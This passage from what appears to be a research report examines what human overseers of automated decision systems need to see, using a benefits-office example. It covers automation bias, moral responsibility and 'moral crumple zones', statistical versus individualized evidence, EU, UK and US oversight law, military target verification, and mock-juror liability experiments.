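Miller's evaluative AI goes further than cognitive forcing because the system does not have to give a recommendation at any stage. Miller explains the idea with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and why. Prudence asks what you are considering, then gives you evidence for and against it and any alternatives you raise.

A benefits official might start with the hypothesis that the claimant hid wages. The system would show a payroll entry that supports it and a mismatched date of birth that counts against it. The official could then ask whether names had been mixed up and see the evidence on that. By the end, the official would have reasons to give the claimant. Miller bases the design on research showing that experts use intuition to pick out a few likely explanations, then look for evidence that supports or contradicts each one.

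When Miller described the two friends during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. But people's preferences are weak evidence of what helps them, since participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study disliked the methods that reduced their over-reliance.

Recchia and colleagues and Jain and colleagues each tested something close to evaluative AI. They showed people arguments for both answers, and this did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Neither experiment fully tested the proposal, because participants received prepared arguments for fixed answers and could not raise their own hypotheses. Both displays also argued for particular verdicts, so they resembled two advisers like Bluster more than one like Prudence.

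Without a recommendation, the official might still anchor on the first hypothesis that came to mind or the first piece of evidence the system listed. Miller also limits the proposal to medium- or high-stakes decisions that people make infrequently and have time to explore. Stopping a family's income has high enough stakes, but an official with a long queue may not have the time.

### Time and overload

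Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists time to assess a system's outputs as one of the conditions for meaningful oversight. Without enough time, people make larger errors even with the evidence in front of them, as pathologists did when working under a countdown in a study by Rosbach and colleagues.

Designs that make people think harder take up more of their time. For example, an official with seven hours to review 60 claims has seven minutes for each. If recording a first judgment adds two minutes per claim, the official can review only about 46 claims a day. The office then has to hire more staff, let the queue grow or accept quicker reviews. If officials respond by typing a careless first answer, the extra step takes time without any benefit.

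Explanations can also slow people down without improving their decisions. Marusich and colleagues found that people took longest to respond after reading the most persuasive rationales, even though timing began only once the whole text had appeared.

Tired or hurried people may also rely more on a rationale. Lane, Boussioux and their colleagues analysed 3,002 screening decisions in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later paper on the competition entries. They link the rationales' influence to the mental load of screening many entries quickly. This is plausible, but the experiment varied the AI's help and not the workload, so it can't show that a lighter load would have made screeners more critical.

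More information can confuse people as well as slow them down. Rollwagen and colleagues also showed their nurses and ward managers forecasts of staffing needs, with or without shaded bands showing the range of likely values. Participants were very good at finding the days that needed action, but poor at finding the days when the forecast was most or least certain, even though an information button explained how to read the bands. Their average confidence in their decisions, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.0 without the bands and 3.9 with them. The bands made no significant difference to how well they answered the questions that appeared in both versions.

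Lower confidence would be useful if it led people to check the doubtful days, but many of these participants couldn't tell which days those were.

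## Who is morally responsible when the overseer saw only a score, or saw the facts?

Suppose both officials in the benefits office stop a family's payment, one after seeing a score of 80% and the other after seeing the payroll record. The wages turn out to belong to another person with the same name. The family loses its income either way, but the officials may not deserve equal blame, because one could not see the record and the other saw it but missed the mistake. Legal liability is a separate question, since it can exist without moral fault.

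### What makes an overseer responsible

Philosophers usually say that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they influenced it and knew enough about what they were doing. Sterz and colleagues add self-control, which an overseer may lose through exhaustion or because the job is too dull to hold anyone's attention. They conclude that an effective overseer meets these three conditions for moral responsibility and a fourth, intending to do the job properly. If they are right, an agency can't make officials responsible for preventing errors just by writing that duty into their job descriptions.

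Both officials influenced the outcome, provided that their decisions counted. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a choice that makes no real difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work. If managers reinstated every flag that an official rejected, the official would have only a pseudo-option. An official who has to fill in a long form to reject a flag still has a real option, though an unattractive one, and the form might reduce the official's blame for leaving the flag in place.

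It is harder to say whether the officials knew enough. The official with the score didn't know about the name, but did know that about one in five claims with that score is proper. If wrongly stopping a payment is harmful enough that an official should be 90% sure before doing it, an official who knew this and stopped the payment at 80% knowingly took a bad risk and is responsible for it, even without knowing what had gone wrong.

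With a score of 98%, stopping the payment would have been the right choice on the information available, so it is hard to blame the official for the rare mistake. An official who could have opened the record with one click has a weaker excuse than one who had no access to it.

The official with the payroll record had enough information to prevent the error, assuming they had the training and time to read it. So they can be blamed for missing the name, and would have deserved credit for noticing it. The official who saw only the score could not have earned that credit.

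Several people can be responsible for the same outcome. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an overseer and the organisation using the system, who can both be responsible if both had the power, knowledge and self-control to deal with a risk. The managers who designed the benefits screen could have added the payroll record and had months to consider it. If they had known from testing how often the system confused people with the same name, they would be more responsible for the mistake than the official who saw only a number.

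### Blame without control

When an automated system fails, blame often falls on the human operator nearest the accident, even when that person had little control over the system. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls such an operator a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator's reputation suffers, while people go on trusting the technology.

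Elish's examples show how misleading information can put operators in this position. In 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. No instrument showed the operators the water level directly, so they had to infer it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but notes that news reports focused much more on "human error" than on the design of the control room.

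A warning system misled the pilots of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. They raised the nose so far that the plane stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. American news reports emphasised the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors on that type of aircraft.

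The public blamed the manufacturer, not the operators, for a series of accidents in the 1980s involving the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. The machine gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The operators could learn of the overdoses only from patients who said they felt pain. The accidents also became public slowly, after months of investigation had traced the fault to the software.

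These cases suggest that people may blame an operator more for having poor information than for having none. Three accidents can't establish this, especially since they differed in many other ways, and Elish describes whom the press and public blamed, not who deserved blame. Still, the official with the payroll record has reason to worry, because an inquiry could point to the name on the screen and ask how anyone missed it.

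Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after overriding a system may accept outputs they doubt, because they can't think of a good enough explanation for rejecting them. An official who saw only a score of "80%" couldn't cite a specific error, such as a wrong name on a record, and would have to write that the score felt wrong.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people feel less responsible when a system limits what they can do. In the experiment, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, they saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced a failure before rating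 their responsibility.

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than participants with more. They also felt they had less influence and knowledge, although everyone watched the same kind of video and saw the same status display. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among participants with two, four or six actions. The group with one action also made the most accurate decisions, because the single action the AI left them was always the correct one.

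The experiment varied people's choices, not their information, so it doesn't show how either benefits official would feel. It also measured felt responsibility, which can differ from actual responsibility. An official might feel guilty about an error nobody could have caught, or feel innocent after ignoring a record on the screen. Faas and colleagues worry that designers could keep people feeling responsible by adding choices that make no difference. A benefits screen might offer "stop the payment" and "refer to a supervisor" when the supervisor approves every stop.

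### Why a high probability may not be enough

On the argument so far, the official with the score seems to have acted reasonably whenever the score was high enough. Some philosophers deny that a high probability is always enough to justify a decision against someone. If they are right, the official could do wrong by relying on the score even when the claim was improper.

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, begin with a well-known puzzle about a bus that causes harm. In one version, a witness who is right about 70% of the time says the bus belongs to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns about 70% of the buses in the area. Courts will generally rely on the witness but not on the company's share, although the chance of a mistake is about 30% in both.

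Their explanation uses a property called sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person most probably wouldn't have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, and the court would not have held Blue Bus responsible. But Blue Bus would still have owned 70% of the buses, so a court relying on that figure would still have held the company responsible.

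Enoch and colleagues do not discuss AI scores, but their idea shows how two claims with the same score can differ. One claim might score 80% because the system found a payroll record of undeclared wages, which it would seldom find for an honest claimant. Another might score 80% because the claimant works for an employment agency, and 80% of past claims from that agency's workers were improper.

If the claimant with the payroll record had been honest, there would almost certainly have been no such record and no flag, whereas the agency worker would have been flagged either way. An official who sees only "80%" can't tell which kind of claim it is. The Dutch childcare benefits model's use of nationality had the same fault as the agency worker's flag, because a parent's nationality is the same whether or not their application is accurate.

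Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, uses causation to explain the difference between individualized and statistical evidence. Suppose a taxi causes an accident, and six out of ten taxis in town that night were red. If a witness says the taxi looked red, the taxi's being red would explain what the witness saw. The number of red taxis in town has no such causal connection with the colour of this one. Thomson suggests that people want evidence with an appropriate causal link to the fact it supports, because such evidence can guarantee that the fact is true.

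Without such a guarantee, a jury that reaches the right verdict is lucky. Thomson is quite sympathetic to the view that imposing a penalty this way is unjust, even if the person deserves it. If the same is true of benefits, an official who stopped the agency worker's payment because of the 80% figure did something wrong, even if the worker had hidden wages.

Thomson also argues that people need to be surer of their guarantee when someone else has more to lose. Someone who put cold chicken in the fridge this morning can normally say they know it is still there, but they ought to get up and look if the person asking would suffer terribly if it were gone. Similarly, an official might reasonably rely on a score when choosing which claim to read first, but should open the file before stopping a family's income.

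### Blame, belief and reasons

Officials who decide a benefits case can also be blaming the claimant. Buchak argues in *Belief, Credence, and Norms* that blame depends on believing that someone did wrong, and that a high probability is not enough. Buchak distinguishes belief from credence, which is a degree of confidence. An official with a credence of 80% that a claimant hid wages has left open the possibility that they didn't, while an official who believes it has ruled that out.

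Buchak imagines someone whose phone disappears from a room containing only Jake and Barbara. Suppose men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones, and the owner knows nothing else relevant. The chance that Jake took it is about 91%, so the owner should bet on Jake if forced to. But Buchak thinks the owner shouldn't believe that Jake did it, and that Jake could fairly object to an accusation. If instead men and women were equally likely to steal, and a witness who is right 90% of the time saw Jake take the phone, the owner could believe that Jake did it, even though the probability would be slightly lower.

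In Buchak's view, credence suits decisions that resemble bets, such as whether to carry an umbrella. Buchak does not apply this to automated decisions, but it could help the benefits office distinguish precautions from accusations. A score of 80% could justify asking a claimant for a payslip, which is a precaution. Finding that the claimant committed fraud is an accusation, and even a score of 98% might not justify it if the score rests only on statistics about similar people. Stopping a payment is harder to classify, because the office may intend it as a precaution while the family experiences it as a punishment.

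Philosophers dispute whether blame and betting need different attitudes. Schulz, in *Decisions about Blame and Punishment*, criticises Buchak's division, while Quanbeck, in *Belief, Blame, and Inquiry*, argues that belief has a special connection with blame, and that a belief can wrong someone in a way a credence cannot.

Anyone who blames the official needs evidence about that official too. Enoch and Spectre, in *Statistical Resentment*, describe a workplace where almost everyone speaks ill of their colleagues behind their backs. They think it would be ridiculous to resent a particular colleague on that basis alone. By the same reasoning, an investigator who finds that nine in ten officials never open the file should check whether a particular official opened it before concluding that the official was careless.

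Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that a person can be responsible for a decision based on a system's output only if they have an explanation of that output available. Ideally, the explanation would give the kind of reasons that people give one another. They focus on cases where the person and the system disagree.

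Suppose a claimant's letter persuades the official that the claim is proper, but the system gives an 80% chance that it is improper. With only the score, the official has to choose between the letter and the system without being able to compare them. If the system adds "the employer reported wages for March", the official can check whether the letter deals with those wages.

Baum and colleagues argue for providing reasons, but a reason can be false. If someone else earned the wages, an official who repeats the system's statement about them gives a bad reason. Requiring the payroll record as well goes beyond Baum and colleagues' argument, but it fits their aim of having someone who can properly answer for the decision.

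An official with only a score could still say that the system is usually right. That explains why the official trusted the system, but the claimant could challenge this reason only with data on thousands of other people's claims.

### The case for trusting a well-tested system

A defender of scores can reply that "it is usually right" is an excellent reason to trust a score. According to reliabilism, a theory in the philosophy of knowledge, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the person understands that process. Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply this to medical AI in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* They argue that doctors can be justified in trusting a system's results if there is good evidence that it is reliable, such as thorough testing and a record of success, even if nobody can follow how it reached them.

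Medicine often works this way. London (2019) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for decades, though its mechanism is still uncertain. A doctor who had refused to prescribe aspirin without an explanation would have left patients in pain for no good reason. Enoch and Spectre likewise say that a doctor who ignored statistics when making a diagnosis would be negligent.

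Reliabilists can also question the contrast between statistics and facts. The bus witness was right about 70% of the time, which is itself a statistic. An official trusts a payroll record because such records are usually accurate. If all evidence is ultimately statistical, it seems arbitrary to accept the record and reject a score that is right just as often.

Thomson answers that statistics can support a claim about causes. If a company's workforce differs greatly in racial make-up from the local population, the figures are evidence that the company intends to discriminate. That intention would explain both the figures and the company's refusal to hire a particular applicant. Thomson can therefore accept that all evidence is ultimately statistical and still ask whether a given piece of evidence has the right causal connection to the case. A score could have that connection if it depended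 on the claimant's own payroll record. The official would need to know what the score was based on, but not necessarily how the system calculated it.

The most serious objection to preferring facts over a score is that more people could wrongly lose income. Suppose a benefits office stops 1,000 payments a year, and officials wrongly stop 20 of them if they follow the score but 40 if they read the records. Officials who read the records can give families better reasons, but 20 more families lose money they were entitled to.

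Enoch and colleagues would take this objection seriously. They ask which of two criminal courts a parent would choose for their children. One convicts only on evidence that can support knowledge. The other is less strict about the kind of evidence, but convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the stricter court would be a mistake, and that the law should never accept more errors just so that its verdicts count as knowledge.

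They defend the law's distrust of bare statistics by appealing to incentives. Suppose almost everyone at a stadium got in without paying, and a court is willing to convict any spectator on that basis. Someone deciding whether to buy a ticket has little reason to pay, because the court will treat them the same either way. The agency worker would face a similar problem if the office stopped payments because of the agency's record, since declaring every wage would not protect them. This is another reason to base decisions on what a claimant did, though a large enough gain in accuracy could outweigh it.

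The argument from reliability does more to excuse the official than to justify the decision to the claimant. If the agency has tested the system on similar claims and similar claimants, and told the official the results, an official who follows a high score has not been reckless. If nobody has tested it, the official has only the agency's word that it is reliable, and the agency is responsible for that assurance.

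Durán and Jongsma argue that even when a result is trustworthy, a doctor still has to deliberate about whether acting on it would be right. Prescribing aspirin also differs morally from accusing someone of fraud. The patient can usually refuse the drug, and nobody blames them for having a headache. A claimant cannot refuse an accusation of fraud, and has more reason to demand an explanation.

### Facts that nobody has time to read

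Giving officials facts they can't use can be unfair to them. If reading a file properly takes ten minutes, an official with seven hours to decide 60 claims can read at most 42 files, so at least 18 families will get a decision from someone who hasn't properly read their file. If the office shows only scores, it can hardly blame the official for missing a name in a file. Once it adds the files, it can say the official had the information, even if there was no time to read it.

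Adding the files doesn't by itself satisfy the knowledge condition. Sterz and colleagues require the overseer to have sufficient knowledge, and a file the overseer had no time to open doesn't provide it. They list time pressure among the things that can prevent an overseer from knowing enough. The official with 60 claims may be responsible for choosing badly which files to read, for example by skipping those of the families with most to lose. But the managers who set the workload are responsible for 18 files going unread.

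The official might still share the blame for deciding claims without reading the files or telling anyone. They could have marked those claims as unchecked or asked for more time. How much blame they deserve depends on what would have happened if they had. If their manager would have moved the deadline, they have little excuse. If the manager would have replaced them with someone faster, they barely had a real choice.

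An inquiry into the family's lost payment would therefore need to establish what was on the screen, how many claims the official had that day, how long the file stayed open and what happened to colleagues who missed their targets. If Australia's Robodebt scheme had shown its staff better evidence but kept the same targets, it could have issued about as many wrong debts and made the staff easier to blame.

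## What does the law require an overseer to be shown?

Whether the benefits official saw enough to satisfy the law depends on the country and the kind of decision. None of the main rules requires a system to display its confidence in each case. Most require that a person be able to understand and override the system, but let the organisation using it decide what that person sees. A few call for the person to examine the basis of a recommendation, or other information about the case.

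| Rule | Applies from | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of war (Additional Protocol I, Article 57) | December 1978 | Do everything feasible to verify a target |
| US exemption for medical software | December 2016 | Review the basis of a recommendation independently |
| EU data protection law (GDPR, Article 22) | May 2018 | Take a meaningful part in the decision |
| UK data protection law (Article 22A) | February 2026 | Take a meaningful part in the decision |
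| California's privacy rules | January 2027 | Analyse the output and any other relevant information |
| EU AI Act (Articles 13, 14 and 26) | December 2027 or August 2028 | Understand the system, interpret its output and override it |

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's main oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so a simple data-matching program might fall outside it. It calls the company that supplies a system the "provider" and the organisation that uses it, such as a benefits office, the "deployer".

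The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to give deployers instructions that state the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups. These facts describe the system in general. An office might learn that the system is right 95% of the time, and less often for people with several employers, but the official reviewing a claim would still not know the system's confidence in its result for that claim, or which records it had used. Providers must supply information for interpreting an output only "where applicable".

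The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to supply the system in a form that lets overseers understand its capacities and limitations, "correctly interpret" its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, although in the studies Green cites the bias persisted even after training. A confidence score might help an official interpret a flag, and a payroll record might help them decide when to override it, but Article 14 mentions neither. It qualifies all of these duties with "as appropriate and proportionate", so an office could probably defend showing either one.

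Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd from camera footage. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. They could do this by comparing the two faces, but hardly by reading a similarity score. The requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas a wrong match can do great harm, and officers, like the London police, may trust matches too readily.

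The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as support. Support could include enough time to read a file, though the article does not mention time. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months. These logs could help an inquiry find out what the system had produced.

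Article 26 uses the phrase "objective and verifiable facts" in a rule about when police can search recorded footage for a suspect's face. Police normally need authorisation from a judge or another authority, but not for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on such facts, if the facts are directly linked to the offence. The facts justify starting the search, and the rule doesn't require police to show them to the person who checks the match. But police may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the system's output, so they need other support for an arrest.

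None of these duties applies yet, because amendments that took effect in July postponed them from August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, including benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market before the December date will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A benefits office with an older system may therefore have more than three years before the Act affects what its officials see.

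### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

An office can't avoid Article 22 by having someone approve every output without checking it. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes 2017 guidelines in which Europe's data protection authorities required a reviewer's involvement to be meaningful. Under the guidelines, the reviewer should also have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. This supports showing the reviewer the payroll record, but the guidelines are an interpretation of the law and don't bind courts.

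In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union examined the role of a credit score. SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay loans. A woman who had been refused a loan asked it for the information behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the lending decisions.

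The Court held that calculating the score could itself be a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have had to give the woman an explanation, and the bank generally would not have had the information to give one.

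Whether the score counts as a decision depends on what lenders do with it. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score was treated as a decision because of a finding of fact about the banks. The same score could be a decision at one bank and background information at another.

Suppose officials in the benefits office stop 97 of every 100 payments that the system scores at 80% or more. If their screen shows only the flag and the score, the office will struggle to argue that anything else determined the result. The office has a better argument if the officials read the payroll records first, because the records may have supported stopping those 97 payments. The judgment does not settle how a court should treat this office, since it concerned a score that one company sold to another, and the Court did not say how much agreement is too much or what a reviewer has to read.

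The EDPS reports that Spanish police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. It suggests that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, organisations should presume that the system is acting autonomously and add effective oversight. The EDPS offers this as practical advice and expressly avoids interpreting Article 22.

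### What the affected person must be told

A second judgment concerns the explanation an organisation owes the person affected. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how.

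Sending the customer the algorithm would not be enough, because few people could understand it. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be more useful. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer can see. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the judgment in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

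This judgment gives the overseer no corresponding right, but an office that can give claimants such an explanation could also give it to its officials. An official who read, for example, "We counted wages that an employer reported for you in March. Without them, your payment would have continued," would know which record to open.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed the largest recent penalty under Article 22 on Uber, which has appealed. *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (Mills & Reeve, 2026) describes how Uber automatically suspended drivers who had low customer ratings or whom it suspected of fraud. *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* (Biçer, 2026) reports that the case covers events from 2020 to 2022 and that Uber says people now take part in these decisions.

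The case is about the lack of a human reviewer, so it gives little guidance on what a reviewer should see. Some drivers were suspected of taking unnecessary detours. A map of the journey could let a reviewer check whether a closed road explained the detour, which a fraud score alone could not.

### The EDPS on mistaken assumptions

The EDPS warned in its 2025 paper that rules based on simple assumptions about oversight can leave organisations with unclear duties. One assumption is that the system will hand over unusual cases, but it may have no means of doing so even when it detects uncertainty. Another is that explanations help people notice errors. In an experiment the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants for imaginary patients were less accurate when the system gave a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation.

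Another assumption is that overseers will correct unfairness if they have the power to. In experiments by the European Commission's research service, 1,400 professionals made decisions about hiring or lending, some with recommendations from an AI. One version of the AI was designed to reduce bias and another was not, but people were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They tended to put their company's interests first, and better information would not have changed that.

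The EDPS's advice to show a confidence score and a rationale is somewhat at odds with its own example of the clinicians, and with the over-reliance that Jain and colleagues found. The EDPS also suggests training overseers on real examples of the system's failures and having some overseers record a judgment before they see the output, which may be more useful.

### The United Kingdom

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Organisations can now make most significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, including a way to contest the result and obtain human review. The restrictions are tighter for sensitive data, such as health data. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". This test mainly determines which safeguards apply. If an office shows its officials too little information, its decisions may be treated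 as solely automated, but that does not necessarily make them unlawful.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explained the test in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should be able to influence the outcome, have the authority to alter it, and understand the system's logic and limitations. They should also take into account "the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based".

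On a natural reading, the benefits official who sees only a flag and a score does not meet this last criterion. In the ICO's example, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee's lateness and a manager then warns the employee. The manager's involvement is meaningful because they review the attendance data before deciding. The guidance does not specify whether the reviewer must open the original record or check that it is correct, so an office might argue that a summary such as "wages reported for March" is enough because it names the relevant factor.

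The reviewer must act before the decision takes effect and apply the criteria to every decision, not just in occasional spot checks. If an office uses confidence scores to route claims, the claims that its system settles alone are therefore solely automated, even if officials later audit a random 5% of them. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the person was involved and to consider how far a decision relies on profiling, which reviewers can find hard to explain or challenge.

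These criteria may change. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the consultation closed on 29 May 2026 and that the ICO planned to publish final guidance that summer. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027.

### The United States

American law comes closest to requiring verifiable information in an exemption for medical software. In 2016, Congress excluded some software that advises health professionals from the definition of a medical device, so it does not need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that the professional can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, which a number alone would not allow, and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

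In its guidance, the FDA expects the software or its labelling to describe the data it uses, how it reaches a recommendation and how its developers tested it. The software should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. A doctor who sees that a recommendation depends on a blood pressure of 180 can check whether the reading belongs to this patient. The FDA also considers how much time the doctor has, because a doctor in an emergency may be unable to review any of this information.

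The FDA's 2022 guidance excluded software that gave a risk score for a specific disease from the exemption, even if a doctor could see how the software calculated the score. Since a revision in January 2026, the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against some software that gives a single output, if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This policy covers some risk scores, but the doctor must still be able to review the basis for them.

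The exemption does not give doctors a general right to see evidence. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify, which excludes most of the radiology systems in the experiments described earlier. Developers can still sell software that falls outside the exemption if it meets the FDA's requirements for devices. In effect, either a doctor must be able to check the recommendation or a regulator must have examined the product. Relying on the regulator resembles Durán and Jongsma's argument that testing can justify trust in a system nobody can follow, although the FDA's review does not show whether the system is right about a particular patient.

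California's privacy regulator has adopted the most explicit definition of human involvement. It applies when businesses use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or loans. According to Rijo, businesses' duties begin on 1 January 2027. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, have the authority to change the decision, and analyse the output along with "any other information that is relevant". If no reviewer meets all three conditions, the business must, among other duties, tell people about the technology and, in many cases, let them opt out.

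A loan officer who sees only a credit score would probably not meet the definition if the business also held the applicant's payslips. The definition does not specify who decides what is relevant. A business that gave its staff a full file but too little time to read it would have to explain how they had analysed the contents. The rules do not apply to a government benefits office.

### Verifying a military target

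The laws of war require officers to check their targets but do not specify what information they must receive. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards this duty as customary law, which binds every state.

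States generally take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including the military situation. A soldier under fire may have a few seconds to decide, while a planner who chooses a building as a target the day before can ask for a new photograph. The duty therefore grows with the time and sources available, so a display that is adequate for the soldier may be inadequate for the planner.

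The protocol requires attackers to treat someone as a civilian "in case of doubt", which Britain's military manual interprets as substantial doubt. The protocol does not set a probability at which a person becomes a lawful target, so lawyers can disagree about whether a score of 90%, roughly the accuracy officers attributed to Lavender, leaves too much doubt.

People who would allow commanders to rely on a score can point out that military intelligence has always been uncertain. An analyst who says a man is "probably" a fighter is also giving a probability, and may be less accurate than a well-tested system. The protocol doesn't prescribe a method of verification, so it doesn't rule out software.

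A confidence score is usually part of the claim that needs verifying. If a system marks a man as a militant with 90% confidence, an officer who reads the score and approves the strike knows the system's confidence level but has not checked whether the identification is correct. A score could help verify the claim if it came from a separate source, such as a second system analysing new drone footage.

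The word "everything" also weighs against relying on a score when better evidence is available. An officer who only reads the score has not done everything feasible if they could have looked at a recent image or asked an analyst who knew the area. The protocol also requires attackers to call off a strike if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The person able to stop the strike therefore needs any new information that arrives after the strike is approved, such as a report that children are entering a building that an old file lists as a barracks.

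Speed makes the duty harder to apply. If an army decides to strike 1,000 targets in a day, its officers may have time only to glance at each one. The army can argue that the military situation required that pace, and the law allows for military needs. But if any pace a commander chose could limit what counted as feasible, an army could reduce its duty to verify targets by using a system that proposed them faster.

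## Who is liable when the overseer follows or overrides the system?

The oversight duties in the AI Act and similar laws apply before anything goes wrong. After someone is harmed, a court may have to decide who must pay. It will often ask whether anyone was negligent, and the answer depends partly on what the overseer's screen showed.

### How courts judge fault

American and German law both require an injured patient to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. A court decides whether there was a breach by asking what a reasonably competent doctor would have done in the circumstances, with the knowledge and resources available. American juries usually decide this after hearing experts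 from each side, while German courts rely heavily on an expert they appoint.

Suppose a court applied the same test to the two benefits officials who stopped a payment because of another person's wages. The official who saw only the 80% score could argue that even a careful person could not have found the wrong name from that screen. The family could reply that a reasonable official would have asked for the payroll record before relying on the score. The official who had the record would be in a weaker position, especially if a log shows that they never opened the file, because the family could then argue that opening it would have saved their income.

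If the screen showed only "improper", the family has more reason to blame the agency that chose the display or the company that designed it. The official could still be liable, since a court could ask why they acted on so little information.

An overridden warning can also become evidence. According to *Radiologist burnout* (2026), some hospitals keep permanent records of AI findings on their images. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone points out an abnormality, jurors can see it for themselves and find it hard to excuse the expert who missed it. A saved AI mark shows jurors the abnormality and proves that the radiologist had the warning at the time.

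Information about a system's weaknesses can also affect a doctor's liability. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about injuries involving software. They found that patients struggle to prove that a doctor should have known an output was unreliable for them, partly because models perform differently for different groups. A warning that a tool is less accurate for patients under 30 would help a careful doctor, but it would also make it easier to sue a doctor who ignored it.

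### Experiments with mock jurors

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how ordinary people apply this standard to doctors who use AI. In the study, 2,000 American adults judged a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a drug or one five times higher, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, so a higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

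Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with new American participants and added German adults and doctors. The table shows the average ratings. (The paper prints one of them as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
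| Standard | Overridden | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| High | Followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High | Overridden | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

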